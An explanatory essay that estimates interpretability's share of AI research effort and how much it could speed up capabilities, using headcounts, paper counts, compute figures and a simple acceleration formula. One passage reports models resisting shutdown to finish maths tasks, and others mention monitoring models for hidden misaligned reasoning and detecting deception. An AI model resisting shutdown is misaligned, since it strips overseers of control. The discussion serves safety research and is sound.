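# Is interpretability too small a field to speed up AI capabilities?

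## The argument and its premises

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, is a vast collection of numbers that a training process adjusts until the network's outputs are good enough. Interpretability is needed because no programmer writes the rules that the network follows, and reading the numbers one at a time reveals almost nothing about those rules. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that most of the debate concerns, tries to reverse-engineer the computations that a trained network performs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profit groups, describes the object of study as the computational mechanisms that underlie a network's capabilities. That description is not specific to safety,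 although the hope of making AI safer draws many researchers to the field.

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same at lower cost. Spillover is capability progress caused by research with some other aim. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activity inside a chatbot that appears whenever the chatbot invents a reference instead of recalling a real one. A safety team could use the pattern to warn users about fabricated answers, but a product team could also use it to train the chatbot to stop inventing references, and the company could then sell the chatbot to law firms that would not have trusted the old version.

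People who expect powerful AI to be dangerous worry about spillover, because faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control the systems. Some of them want interpretability researchers to share their findings only within a trusted circle. Proponents of the field-size argument reply that capabilities research has so many more people and so much more computing power that whatever interpretability adds is negligible.

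### Three routes for spillover

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan start from the observation that people who understand a system better find it easier to improve, much as a better understanding of biology led to better medicine. They then distinguish three routes by which interpretability might advance capabilities.

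**Direct insight.** Trying to make a network easier to understand might itself make the network more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case where this had happened. The closest example they could cite was a paper on SoLU, an altered network component that made models somewhat more interpretable with almost no loss in performance. Stephen Casper, one of several researchers whose opinions they printed, thought that making a network more interpretable usually makes it less capable. He wrote that compressing a network or dividing it into modules tends to make it more interpretable but worse at its task, though he allowed for exceptions such as tools that edit what a model has learned.

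**An interpretability finding can motivate a capabilities researcher to build something new.** Two capabilities papers cited the AI company Anthropic's work on induction heads, small mechanisms inside language models that continue patterns, as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed this to Hobbhahn and Chan. This route is hard to trace because the interpretability researcher need not take part in the later work and may never hear of it.

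Developers improve models by trying a change, testing the result and trying again. If a tool could reliably show whether a network had learned a particular concept, a developer trying to teach it that concept could repeat this cycle much faster. The tool would work equally well for removing a dangerous tendency or adding a profitable skill.

Up to early 2023, there was little sign that any of the three routes had been used much. According to Hobbhahn and Chan, most capability advances had come from high-level ideas combined with trial and error. Apart from the two papers, they attributed very few gains to studying concrete networks.

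### Where the argument comes from

Paul Christiano made the general form of the argument in defence of his own work. At OpenAI he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers they rate highly. He regarded it as a first step in safety research. Critics said it had made AI more useful and profitable, and so hastened dangerous capabilities.

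Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, replied that RLHF did not matter much to the companies' profits, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that we should expect safety research as a whole to cause only a small part of total capability progress, for three reasons. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI. They are not trying to accelerate it, so any acceleration they cause is a by-product of other work. And AI research is "a domain with diminishing returns to simultaneous human effort", which means that a 10 per cent larger workforce produces less than 10 per cent more progress in the same year, because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's experiments and wait for the same results.

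This is a default expectation, and Christiano allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn it. The first commenter under his post thought RLHF was such a case, because ChatGPT differed little from its predecessor GPT-3 except in RLHF, and by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft it had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that training on good sample dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would soon have noticed how good language models were anyway. He also objected that anyone who credits one product with an effect of that size must credit OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and the surprising success of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) on the same scale, and that the credits then add up to many times the investment they are supposed to explain.

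The adding-up rule is a valid check on enthusiasm about interpretability as much as about RLHF, because giving one field a large share of the credit leaves less for all the others. But the rule cannot determine how large any single share is, which requires examining the particular case.

A commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post applied the argument to interpretability, claiming that so few people work on it and so many work on capabilities that publishing interpretability findings is very good for relative progress. The commenter thought that anyone who disagrees needs a strong argument that interpretability in particular helps capabilities, and saw no such argument and no evidence for one. According to a later comment in the same exchange, getting more performance out of the standard training method is hard and many people are trying, so researchers who are not trying will probably not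 manage it by accident.

An opposing commenter in that exchange wrote that anyone who wanted to build human-level AI as fast as possible should hire interpretability researchers, whose work was more promising for that purpose than 95 per cent of academic machine-learning research. The two sides ended by debating, without survey data, the odds that any interpretability piece by Chris Olah, a leading figure in the field, would be among the most mentioned if good engineers were asked for the ten most useful things to read.

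### Three premises

Drawn together, these statements make an argument with three premises:

1. Interpretability is a tiny share of the people, computing power and money that go into AI research.
2. Its share of capability progress is no larger than its share of those inputs.
3. A contribution that small does not matter beside the safety benefit of the research.

If all three hold, interpretability researchers can disregard spillover when they choose what to study and what to publish.

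Two terms make premise 2 more exact. A field's *input share* is its fraction of all the effort that goes into AI research. Its *relative yield* is the capability progress it produces per unit of effort, divided by the same figure for capabilities research. Premise 2 is then the claim that interpretability's relative yield is one or less. At a relative yield of one, an hour spent on interpretability would advance capabilities as much as an hour spent on capabilities directly. That seems too high, mainly because the two fields have different aims.

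Diminishing returns support premise 2 less than they seem to. An additional researcher adds less on questions that many people already study. But if interpretability researchers work on questions that few capabilities researchers ask, an hour of their time could turn up something that another hour of the usual experiments would not. We can't tell from the number of researchers whether capability depends on those questions.

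Premise 3 is as much a value judgement as a measurement. One of the researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, named only as Richard, thought it straightforwardly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work, because so many other dangers were more worrying. How small the contribution looks also depends on whether it is one researcher's or the whole field's. One commenter on the post maintained that almost no individual has a substantial effect on capabilities. Another agreed, but replied that a norm about publication affects many researchers at once and might change the speed of capability progress by something like 10 per cent. That figure was a guess, but a policy for the whole field may still matter even if each researcher's own effect is negligible.

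The main counterclaim is that interpretability is small but that size does not predict effect, which contradicts premise 2. Progress in AI, on this view, depends on a few ideas, and a small field can supply one of them. Hobbhahn and Chan describe impactful findings as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few account for most of the total impact. Their candidate is a breakthrough in understanding superposition, the way a network packs in more concepts than it has neurons, which might lead to designs that cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. They also warn that a run of harmless minor publications is weak evidence that a more important one will be harmless.

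Another difficulty concerns premises 2 and 3 together. Hobbhahn and Chan think it likely that interpretability's value for capabilities is proportional to its value for alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. Lucius Bushnaq, another of the researchers they consulted, suggested that aligning a language model and detecting deception in it would probably require understanding such models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, in ordinary program code. He expected that anyone who understood models that well could improve them enormously, since developers had found the existing designs largely by guesswork. In his opinion, interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was not yet any good. Neel Nanda, who also works on mechanistic interpretability, agreed that the field had so far done little for either alignment or capabilities and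 that success would probably help both, but he still judged it far better on balance than most capabilities work.

If capabilities spillover is proportional to safety benefit, a defender of the field-size argument must compare the two at the same stage of the field's development, not a weak field's small spillover with a strong field's large safety benefit. Nanda's position is consistent with this proportionality, because spillover could grow with the safety benefit and remain a small fraction of it. The evidence from 2023 cannot distinguish his view from Bushnaq's, because on both views a young and ineffective field would have little effect on capabilities.

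### The absolute and the relative version

Christiano puts the argument in absolute terms, claiming that safety research causes only a small part of total capability progress. The commenter's mention of relative progress suggests a second version, in which the same insight advances a small field proportionally more than a large one. Publishing the insight would then improve the balance between the two fields even if both use it.

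An example with invented numbers illustrates the relative version. Suppose interpretability has 100 researchers, capabilities research has 10,000, and a new finding saves each field ten researcher-years of work. By simple division, the finding moves interpretability forward by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, and capabilities research by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. Both fields save the same amount of work, but that amount is a larger share of what the smaller field does in a year.

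The result depends on the finding saving a fixed amount of work. Many findings save more work when more people use them, and any number of people can use an idea or a tool at once. If the finding is a diagnostic tool that makes every user 1 per cent more productive, both fields move 1 per cent faster, so the small field loses its proportional advantage and the large one gains a hundred times as many researcher-years. Tools that speed up iteration work this way, and a general insight that thousands of engineers can apply may too. Hobbhahn and Chan argue that most people who work on machine learning do not care about alignment, so most of the audience for a widely publicised finding will be more interested in what it can do for capabilities. James Payor, a commenter on their post, described a repeated pattern in which researchers gain some understanding of their networks and somebody then uses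 it to build a larger or more complicated network that nobody understands. The size of the capabilities field makes that more likely, because more people are in a position to do it.

Which version matters more depends on what one hopes to influence. For someone who wants to delay powerful AI, the absolute version matters more, because even a few days' acceleration is a setback, however much interpretability gains. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the technology's progress is too powerful to stop but that people can still change the order in which they build things. On that view, the balance between the two fields matters more than when either arrives. Even then, progress in interpretability is only a means. If the field advances by a tenth from a very low base, researchers may still be unable to tell whether a model is deceiving its users.

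The premises call for different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 needs a count, which is in "How large interpretability is beside capabilities research". "From a share of effort to days of acceleration" calculates the amount of time that premises 1 and 2 together imply, and includes Christiano's estimate of his own effect. "Whether one insight can outweigh a difference in size" tests premise 2 against the history of algorithmic progress, and "What interpretability findings have contributed to model capabilities" tests it against the record of actual findings. "Whether a small contribution can be neglected" covers premise 3.

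## How large interpretability is beside capabilities research

Premise 1 is that interpretability's input share (*s*) is tiny. *s* depends on who counts as an interpretability researcher and on how much of AI research the total includes. Published counts differ on both.

### People

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), Stephen McAleese listed 67 active organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimated the full-time staff of each. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he describes as an intuitive guess. His total was 604 people, about twice his estimate for 2022. Ten of the organisations are labelled "interpretability", and their estimated staff add up to 122, a fifth of the total. Anthropic accounts for 40 of them, the start-up Goodfire for 29, the non-profit lab Transluce for 15 and David Bau's university group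 for 12.

The figure of 122 is approximate because McAleese gave each organisation a single label. It includes all the safety researchers he counted at Anthropic, even any who study something else. It excludes all 30 at Google DeepMind, although DeepMind has a mechanistic interpretability team, and all 15 at OpenAI, whom he counted under the safety of language models.

The total is probably too low as well. One commenter thought that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen since his previous count, perhaps because he tended to find researchers some years after they entered the field, and suggested that the 2025 figure should be 50 to 100 per cent higher. McAleese replied that a change of method explained part of the rise. A correction of that size would raise 122 to between 183 and 244. Similarly, Neel Nanda, who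 runs DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that the field had grown to "a couple of hundred people".

ICLR, one of machine learning's main conferences, had 21,674 reviewers for its 2026 meeting (ICLR, 2026), which gives a rough minimum for the size of the field. Two hundred interpretability specialists would be 0.9 per cent of that number, and a smaller share of the whole field, since many researchers did not review for ICLR that year.

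The share is higher at Anthropic, the company that has invested most visibly in interpretability. Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026), so McAleese's 40 would be 1.7 per cent of them. But McAleese made his count in September, and the company had more than doubled in a matter of months. If the workforce was half as large when he counted, the share would be about 3.5 per cent. The workforce also includes salespeople, lawyers and others who do no research. If half the staff were technical, which is only an assumption, 40 people would be about 7 per cent of them.

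Interpretability probably makes up a smaller share of research at other frontier developers. Amodei wrote that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had "some interpretability efforts" and urged them to put more resources into it, whereas Anthropic's founders made it central from the start. He has a commercial interest in drawing that contrast, but McAleese's numbers are at least consistent with it.

Such counts go out of date quickly. Late in 2026 Anthropic postponed the training of its next model and moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. These people went to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, not specifically to interpretability. Still, the later transfer alone was more than twice the size of the entire safety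 staff that McAleese had attributed to the company a year earlier. The transfers also reduced capabilities research.

Headcounts don't clearly show whether the share is rising or falling. McAleese's fitted curve shows technical safety staff growing by 21 per cent a year. A commenter compared that with a chart of capabilities researchers, whose number seemed to grow by 30 to 40 per cent a year, which would mean that safety's share was falling. But McAleese's method understates growth, because he assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the year it was founded. DeepMind's 30 safety researchers therefore appear in his data for 2010. Within safety research, interpretability may have become less popular. MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, deliberately reduced the proportion of interpretability in its early 2025 cohort of about 80 fellows and took on more work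 in evaluations, oversight and control.

### Papers

Paper counts have an advantage over headcounts because one procedure can classify interpretability and everything else. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a survey from mid-2026, covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract. It labelled 2,328 papers as AI safety and 657 of those as interpretability, the largest of 17 safety subfields. Interpretability therefore made up 1.2 per cent of all accepted papers.

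That average covers a period of rapid growth. Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of the total in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. The three conferences accepted only 215 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2023, so at least 442 of the 657 interpretability papers date from 2024 or later. The conferences accepted 33,133 papers in those later years, which puts interpretability's share since 2024 between 1.3 and 2.0 per cent. The share in 2026 alone could be higher. It would be 2.3 per cent if interpretability still made up 28 per cent of safety papers, as it did over the whole period.

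Most of the growth in safety papers has come from outside specialist safety organisations. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 were linked to a safety organisation or funder on the survey's list. If interpretability papers follow the same pattern, a headcount built from a list of organisations, such as McAleese's, leaves out most of the people who write them. But many of those people may spend only part of their time on interpretability, so the paper count does not imply that the headcount missed thousands of specialists.

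The survey covers only main-conference papers, so it misses the large part of safety research that appears as workshop papers, preprints and blog posts. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, publishes much of its work on its own website. The survey also misses capabilities research that companies keep secret, which includes much of their best work. These two omissions bias the ratio in opposite directions, and it is unclear which is larger.

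Interpretability's share is larger under a broader definition that includes explainable AI, an older field that produces explanations of individual model decisions. The survey put explainable AI in a separate class with truthfulness and reliability. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm* (root, 2025), a post on an academic forum, sorted the submissions to ICLR 2026 by primary research area and found 689 on explainable AI, or 3.5 per cent of the 19,658 papers in the analysis. The tally is unofficial and not entirely careful, since the post also mentions about 100,000 reviewers, several times the official number. Its submission total, however, is within 2 per cent of ICLR's own figure of 19,525.

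### All of machine learning, or only the frontier

A commenter under Christiano's post on RLHF objected to comparing alignment with machine learning as a whole. The commenter granted that far more people work in machine learning than in alignment, but wrote that the vast majority of them are not much concerned with general AI and want to make progress on some local problem. Someone who works on recognizing crop diseases from photographs may publish at the same conferences as chatbot developers but contribute nothing to their work. If nine in ten machine learning researchers were like that, only a tenth of the field would be relevant to the comparison.

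The table shows how much the choice can change the ratio. Both "if" figures in it are assumptions for illustration.

| Interpretability count | Wide denominator | Share | Narrow denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 specialists | 21,674 reviewers for ICLR 2026 | 0.9% | 2,167, if one reviewer in ten moves the frontier | 9% |
| 40 staff at Anthropic | About 2,300 employees | 1.7% | 1,150, if half of them are technical | 3.5% |
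| 689 ICLR submissions on explainable AI | 19,658 submissions | 3.5% | 3,962 submissions on foundation models | 17% |

The commenter was right that the wide denominator makes interpretability look too small. But the 9 and 17 per cent in the table are too high, because they exclude all capabilities researchers who work far from the frontier but include the interpretability researchers who do. Many papers on explainable AI concern medical classifiers or small image models, and they influence frontier systems as little as the crop-disease paper does. About a third of the specialists on McAleese's list work at Anthropic. If only that third is counted, the top row compares about 66 people with 2,167, and the share falls from 9 to 3 per cent.

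It is also hard to say which researchers advance frontier AI. Christiano pointed out in the same discussion that the transformer came from ordinary language-processing researchers at Google whose work had no connection with alignment. Researchers working on a specific problem can produce something that every frontier developer later uses. Counting only people who say they are building general AI would have left those researchers out. The appropriate total to compare interpretability with is therefore smaller than all of machine learning and larger than the staff of a few companies.

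The same commenter argued that progress on capabilities is much easier than progress on alignment. Christiano replied that the relevant comparison is how much safety researchers accelerate AI relative to capabilities researchers. Easy capability gains would not change that comparison, he argued, because they would be easy for both groups.

### One definition for effort and results

Changing the definition of interpretability can alter *s* as much as changing the denominator. Anthropic tells applicants to its interpretability team that people "mean many different things" by the word, and that the team focuses on mechanistic interpretability. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a catalogue of safety research, says the category "isn't very conceptually clean". It lists 33 papers on reverse engineering, 9 on extracting what a model knows and 11 on detecting lies, and some of the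 lie detectors examine only a model's output.

Interpretability researchers do not always look inside the model. Nanda described to Wiblin how his team investigated a report that models resisted being shut down while solving mathematics problems. Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the models' written reasoning and found that they were trying to finish the problems. When he told them that another AI would complete the task, the resistance disappeared. The team stopped there, without needing to examine the models' internals. The hours spent on this project count as interpretability research if the field includes everything its teams do, but not if it includes only work that examines a model's internals.

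The boundary is also shifting. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's team moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks into understandable parts. The team now prioritises work that could help safety within about 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they do not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. As such tools become part of ordinary training and monitoring, more engineers who would not call themselves interpretability researchers will use them.

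The field-size argument can work with any of these definitions, provided that the same one applies to effort and to results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that specialists supply 1 per cent of research effort and produce 0.5 per cent of capability progress, while everyone who ever examines a model's internals, specialists included, supplies 5 per cent of the effort and produces 5 per cent of the progress. The relative yield is then about 0.5 for the specialists and exactly 1 for the wider group. Combining the specialists' effort with the wider group's progress would wrongly give a yield of about 5.

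An estimate of relative yield is only meaningful if it counts results and effort for the same group. Dividing the wider group's results by the specialists' effort gives a relative yield of about 5, which makes interpretability seem to contribute a remarkable amount to capabilities. The opposite mistake, dividing the specialists' results by the wider group's effort, gives about 0.1 and makes interpretability seem harmless. Critics may make the first mistake by crediting interpretability with any advance that involved looking inside a network, then pointing out how few interpretability researchers there are. Defenders make the second when they measure effort by all the work on model internals but look for spillover only in the publications of a few well-known teams.

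The specialist definition, which counts only the work of people whose main job is interpretability, is more useful here because the dispute is about what those people should study and publish. If an engineer on a product team checks a network's activations to fix a failing training run, both the work and the resulting gain count as capabilities research. Advances that build on a specialist's published finding are harder to assign, because other people did the later work and the credit has to be divided.

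### Computing power and money

Interpretability's share of computing power is probably smaller than its share of people. Amodei recommends the subject to academics partly because they can study many parts of it without huge computing resources. One of the largest interpretability projects is Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders that Nanda's team trained on Google's Gemma 2 models and released. Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that separate a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, the project needed 20 petabytes of storage and "GPT-3-level compute". The second figure is a loose comparison and may well be too high. Even if it is right, GPT-3 dates from 2020, and developers have used far more computing power for their leading models since then.

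In September 2026, Anthropic reported that safety work had taken about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week in July, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Interpretability accounts for a fifth of the safety researchers in McAleese's list and 28 per cent of the safety papers in the conference survey. If its share of Anthropic's safety computing was between those two figures, interpretability would have used 1.2 to 1.7 per cent of the company's research and development computing that week.

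That estimate rests on a single week at one company and on fractions from elsewhere. Anthropic calls its safety figure conservative, so the true figure may be higher. But interpretability may need less computation than other safety work, and Anthropic's particular commitment to interpretability makes it atypical of the industry.

Spending is harder to divide, because a developer's largest bills cover both research and customers' use of its products. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's list of Anthropic's actions that includes deals for $500 billion of computing power. Any plausible interpretability budget would be tiny beside that sum, but so would most other research budgets. Spending on researchers is a fairer comparison. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, made a rough estimate of staffing at the AI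 companies and wrote that investment in safety roles looked "like a rounding error" beside the money for more powerful systems. By her estimate, everyone who works on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and interpretability researchers are only some of those people.

### When AI agents do the research

Measuring a field by headcount makes sense as long as people do the research. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's report on the company's September account. An agent here is a copy of an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing a program. That is about 13 times the number of people Anthropic employed at the end of 2025. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, which draws on the same account, the company's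 AI model, Claude, did at least large chunks of the work in more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development. In 26 per cent it led, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

Thirty thousand agents are not equivalent to 30,000 researchers. Many may be doing small jobs that a person would finish in minutes, and their number can change from one day to the next. But agents can replace a good deal of human labour in some kinds of research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine agents an open-ended safety problem, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. In 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, they closed 97 per cent of the gap between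 the initial performance and the target. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week.

That works out at about $22 per hour of agent time. The agents' success on one problem with a measurable score does not show that they could do as well where researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation, as they often do in interpretability. But where agents can do the work, a team's computing budget limits its output more than its staff size does.

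The effect on *s* depends on who gets the agents. In the earlier invented case of 100 interpretability researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, if every researcher directs ten agents, total effort rises and the ratio does not change. If the company instead gives each capabilities researcher twenty agents and each interpretability researcher five, interpretability has about 1 per cent of the people but about 0.25 per cent of the agents. That difference would show up in a measure of computing power but not in a headcount.

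Anthropic's allocation of computing power for AI-driven research seems to have favoured safety, at least in the week the company measured. Safety received about 12 per cent of that computing power, twice its share of all research computing. If interpretability again received 20 to 28 per cent of safety's share, it had 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of the computing power for AI-driven research.

For these reasons, the share of computing power is likely to become the better measure of effort as agents take over more of the work. It includes both the computing power used to run the agents and the experiments that people and agents carry out. Anthropic itself notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computation. By this measure, a field that works by careful thought on small models would look smaller than it is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues,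 2026) suggests tracking capital's share of AI research spending, among other measures, partly to find out whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Outsiders can't yet do much of this, because almost all the evidence comes from what *When AI Builds AI*, published by Georgetown University's technology policy research centre CSET, calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

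### A range for the input share

For the specialist community, a defensible range for *s* is 0.5 to 3 per cent. Dividing McAleese's uncorrected count of 122 specialists by the number of ICLR reviewers gives 0.6 per cent, and the true figure for all of machine learning is somewhat lower if the field has many more researchers than ICLR has reviewers. The share of conference papers since 2024 and the estimate from Anthropic's research computing are both between 1 and 2 per cent. The upper limit allows for a narrower denominator and for Anthropic's AI-driven work. Interpretability researchers could make up more than 3 per cent of Anthropic's technical staff, but the other large developers probably bring the average down.

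One per cent is a reasonable single value for *s*. It is below most of the estimates from Anthropic and the conferences because Anthropic is unusually committed to interpretability, and academic papers make up a larger share of publications than of the computing power behind frontier models. Including explainable AI would raise *s* to perhaps 4 per cent, and including every engineer who inspects a network's internals would raise it further, but everything those people achieve would then also have to be credited to interpretability.

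## From a share of effort to days of acceleration

Premise 2 limits interpretability's share of capability progress to its share of research effort. A short calculation turns that limit into an estimate of how much sooner powerful AI arrives because of interpretability.

Write *s* for the input share and *k* for the relative yield. If the rest of AI research produces 1 − *s* units of capability progress, interpretability produces *ks* units. Its share of all capability progress, *c*, is therefore

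*c* = *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

When *k* is 1, *c* equals *s*, which is the most that premise 2 allows.

Now suppose that interpretability had no effect on capabilities and that nothing else changed. Effective research effort would shrink by the fraction *c*. How much that slows progress depends on the returns to effort, λ (lambda), which is the percentage rise in the rate of progress when total research effort rises by 1 per cent. If the rate varies as effort to the power λ, progress that took *T* years would take longer by

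*T* × ((1 − *c*)^(−λ) − 1)

years, which is roughly *T*λ*c* when *c* is small.

Suppose *s* is 1 per cent, λ is 0.5 and *T* is five years. At *k* = 1, interpretability makes the capabilities reached at the end of the five years arrive about 9 days sooner. At *k* = 0.1, they arrive about 1 day sooner. At *k* = 10, interpretability accounts for 9 per cent of capability progress, and the capabilities arrive about 90 days sooner.

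The range of 0.5 to 3 per cent for *s* in "How large interpretability is beside capabilities research" matters less than the uncertainty in *k*. At *k* = 1, it gives between 5 and 28 days of acceleration. Two people can agree that interpretability is 1 per cent of the field and still disagree about whether it speeds up capabilities by a day or by three months, so the size of the field can't answer the question until somebody puts bounds on *k*.

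The answer also depends on what the researchers would otherwise do. The formula compares the present with a world in which their work has no effect on capabilities. If they would instead do average work on capabilities teams, interpretability with a *k* of 0.1 delays powerful AI by about 8 days, because their capabilities work would have accelerated it more.

### Growth in effort and computing power

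The calculation leaves out two facts about AI development, and both make the delay shorter.

Developers improve models through research and by training them with more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of the growth from each. The computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. By one estimate, they have cut it to a tenth each year across all stages of training. On these figures, research accounts for roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the combined growth (measured in logarithms, because the two factors multiply). If spillover affects only the growth from research, the 9 days at *k* = 1 become 4 to 6.

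The division is not clean, since better algorithms also earn money that buys more chips. That route matters in the dispute about RLHF below.

Research effort is also growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Effort that doubles every year grows by 1 per cent in about five days. If it fell by 1 per cent, it would return to its old level in about five days, so the delay can't exceed about five days at *k* = 1, whatever λ is. With λ at 0.5 the delay is about 4 days, and at *k* = 10 it is about 42 days instead of 90. If shortages of electricity or capital end this growth, the longer delays apply again.

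### What an hour of interpretability is worth

The usual reason to expect *k* below 1 is that interpretability researchers are not trying to make models more capable. They often study networks that are already trained, and they choose questions because the answers might help people understand or control those networks. A capabilities researcher can test a useful finding in the next training run, but an interpretability researcher may publish the same finding and move on, so it doesn't affect capabilities until someone else sees a use for it.

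Cunningham and colleagues make a different argument, using a standard result from economics: when a firm minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 per cent more of that input. If an extra dollar spent on one input produced more than an extra dollar spent on another, the firm would move money until the difference disappeared. A developer that cared only about capabilities would therefore expand its interpretability team until the last dollar spent there brought as much progress as the last dollar spent anywhere else, which would make *k* equal to 1. A developer that also wanted the safety benefit would spend more on interpretability, pushing *k* below 1. On this argument, a *k* of 10 would mean that some of the best-funded companies were ignoring a cheap source of progress.

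The companies may be badly informed, in which case I would not put much weight on that conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when firms fail to minimise costs, their spending still shows what they believe about each input, but those beliefs can be wrong. A company also counts only the gains it keeps. If it publishes a finding that helps every developer, the effect on AI progress as a whole is larger than the effect on its own models. Finally, the argument concerns the effect of the last dollar spent, whereas *c* depends on the average effect per dollar, which one important early result could raise a great deal.

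Publication might even raise *k* above 1. Companies keep much of their capabilities research secret, so several of them may do the same work to discover the same thing. A published interpretability result is available to all of them at once. An hour of open research could therefore be worth more to the industry than an hour of secret research of the same quality.

Managers at AI companies could help narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Also asking them how much slower their work would have been without any interpretability findings would give a rough first estimate of *k*. The answers would be guesses, but the managers know which findings their teams have used.

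### What one more researcher adds

In the example, λ is 0.5, so 1 per cent more effort produces only half a per cent more speed. A value below 1 represents the diminishing returns that Christiano had in mind, and the lower it is, the less any small group adds to speed.

Economists disagree about whether λ is below 1 in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume in their model that it is at most 1. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged existing central estimates for three branches of AI research and got 1.40. At that value, 1 per cent more effort would speed up progress by 1.4 per cent.

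| Relative yield *k* | Share of progress *c* | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days |
| 1 | 1% | 9 days | 18 days | 26 days |
| 10 | 9.2% | 90 days | 184 days | 263 days |

The table uses the same *s* and *T* as the example, with constant effort. The higher λ nearly triples the delay.

There are good reasons to doubt the 1.40 figure. The estimates behind it measure research labour by counting the people who published papers in each branch. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to research may have come from the rapid growth in computing power over the same years.

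The historical record also provides little information about λ on its own. Cunningham and colleagues show that when progress is steady, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives λ divided by β, where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose efficiency triples each year while effort doubles. A λ of 0.5 with a β of about 0.3 would fit that history as well as a λ of 1.4 with a β of about 0.9.

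A single λ may also be the wrong description, because some research needs serial time, which is calendar time that extra people cannot shorten. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, and a team that needs the result has to wait. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a model with an extra parameter for such limits. Where progress depends on serial steps, losing 1 per cent of the researchers might not slow it at all, but a tool that showed in the second week that a three-month run was going wrong could speed it up considerably.

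Diminishing returns need not reduce a small field's contribution if its work doesn't duplicate other research. The formula pools all effort before applying λ. Suppose instead that interpretability and capabilities research are separate lines of work, and that the output of each is the square root of its effort (λ = 0.5 within each line). Interpretability's 1 per cent of effort then gives 0.1, while the other 99 per cent gives 0.995. Interpretability produces 9 per cent of the total, as it would in the pooled formula with a *k* of 10, and losing it would set progress back by about six months over five years.

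That result depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the questions interpretability researchers ask matter as much for capabilities as all the questions capabilities researchers ask. If they matter a tenth as much, interpretability's share falls to 1 per cent and the delay to 18 days. The second is that capabilities research is a single line of work, although it includes new network designs, better training data and faster software for chips. If it consists of 99 lines, each as large and useful as interpretability, interpretability is one line in a hundred and its share is again 1 per cent. Distinctness raises *k* only if interpretability differs more from the kinds of capabilities research than they do from one another.

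### When experiments are scarce

So far, effort has meant people and computing power together. If developers have plenty of researchers but too little computing power to test their ideas, the number of researchers is a poor guide to the speed of progress.

How much extra researchers speed up progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers can make up for scarce computing power by designing better experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can contribute. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more computing power.

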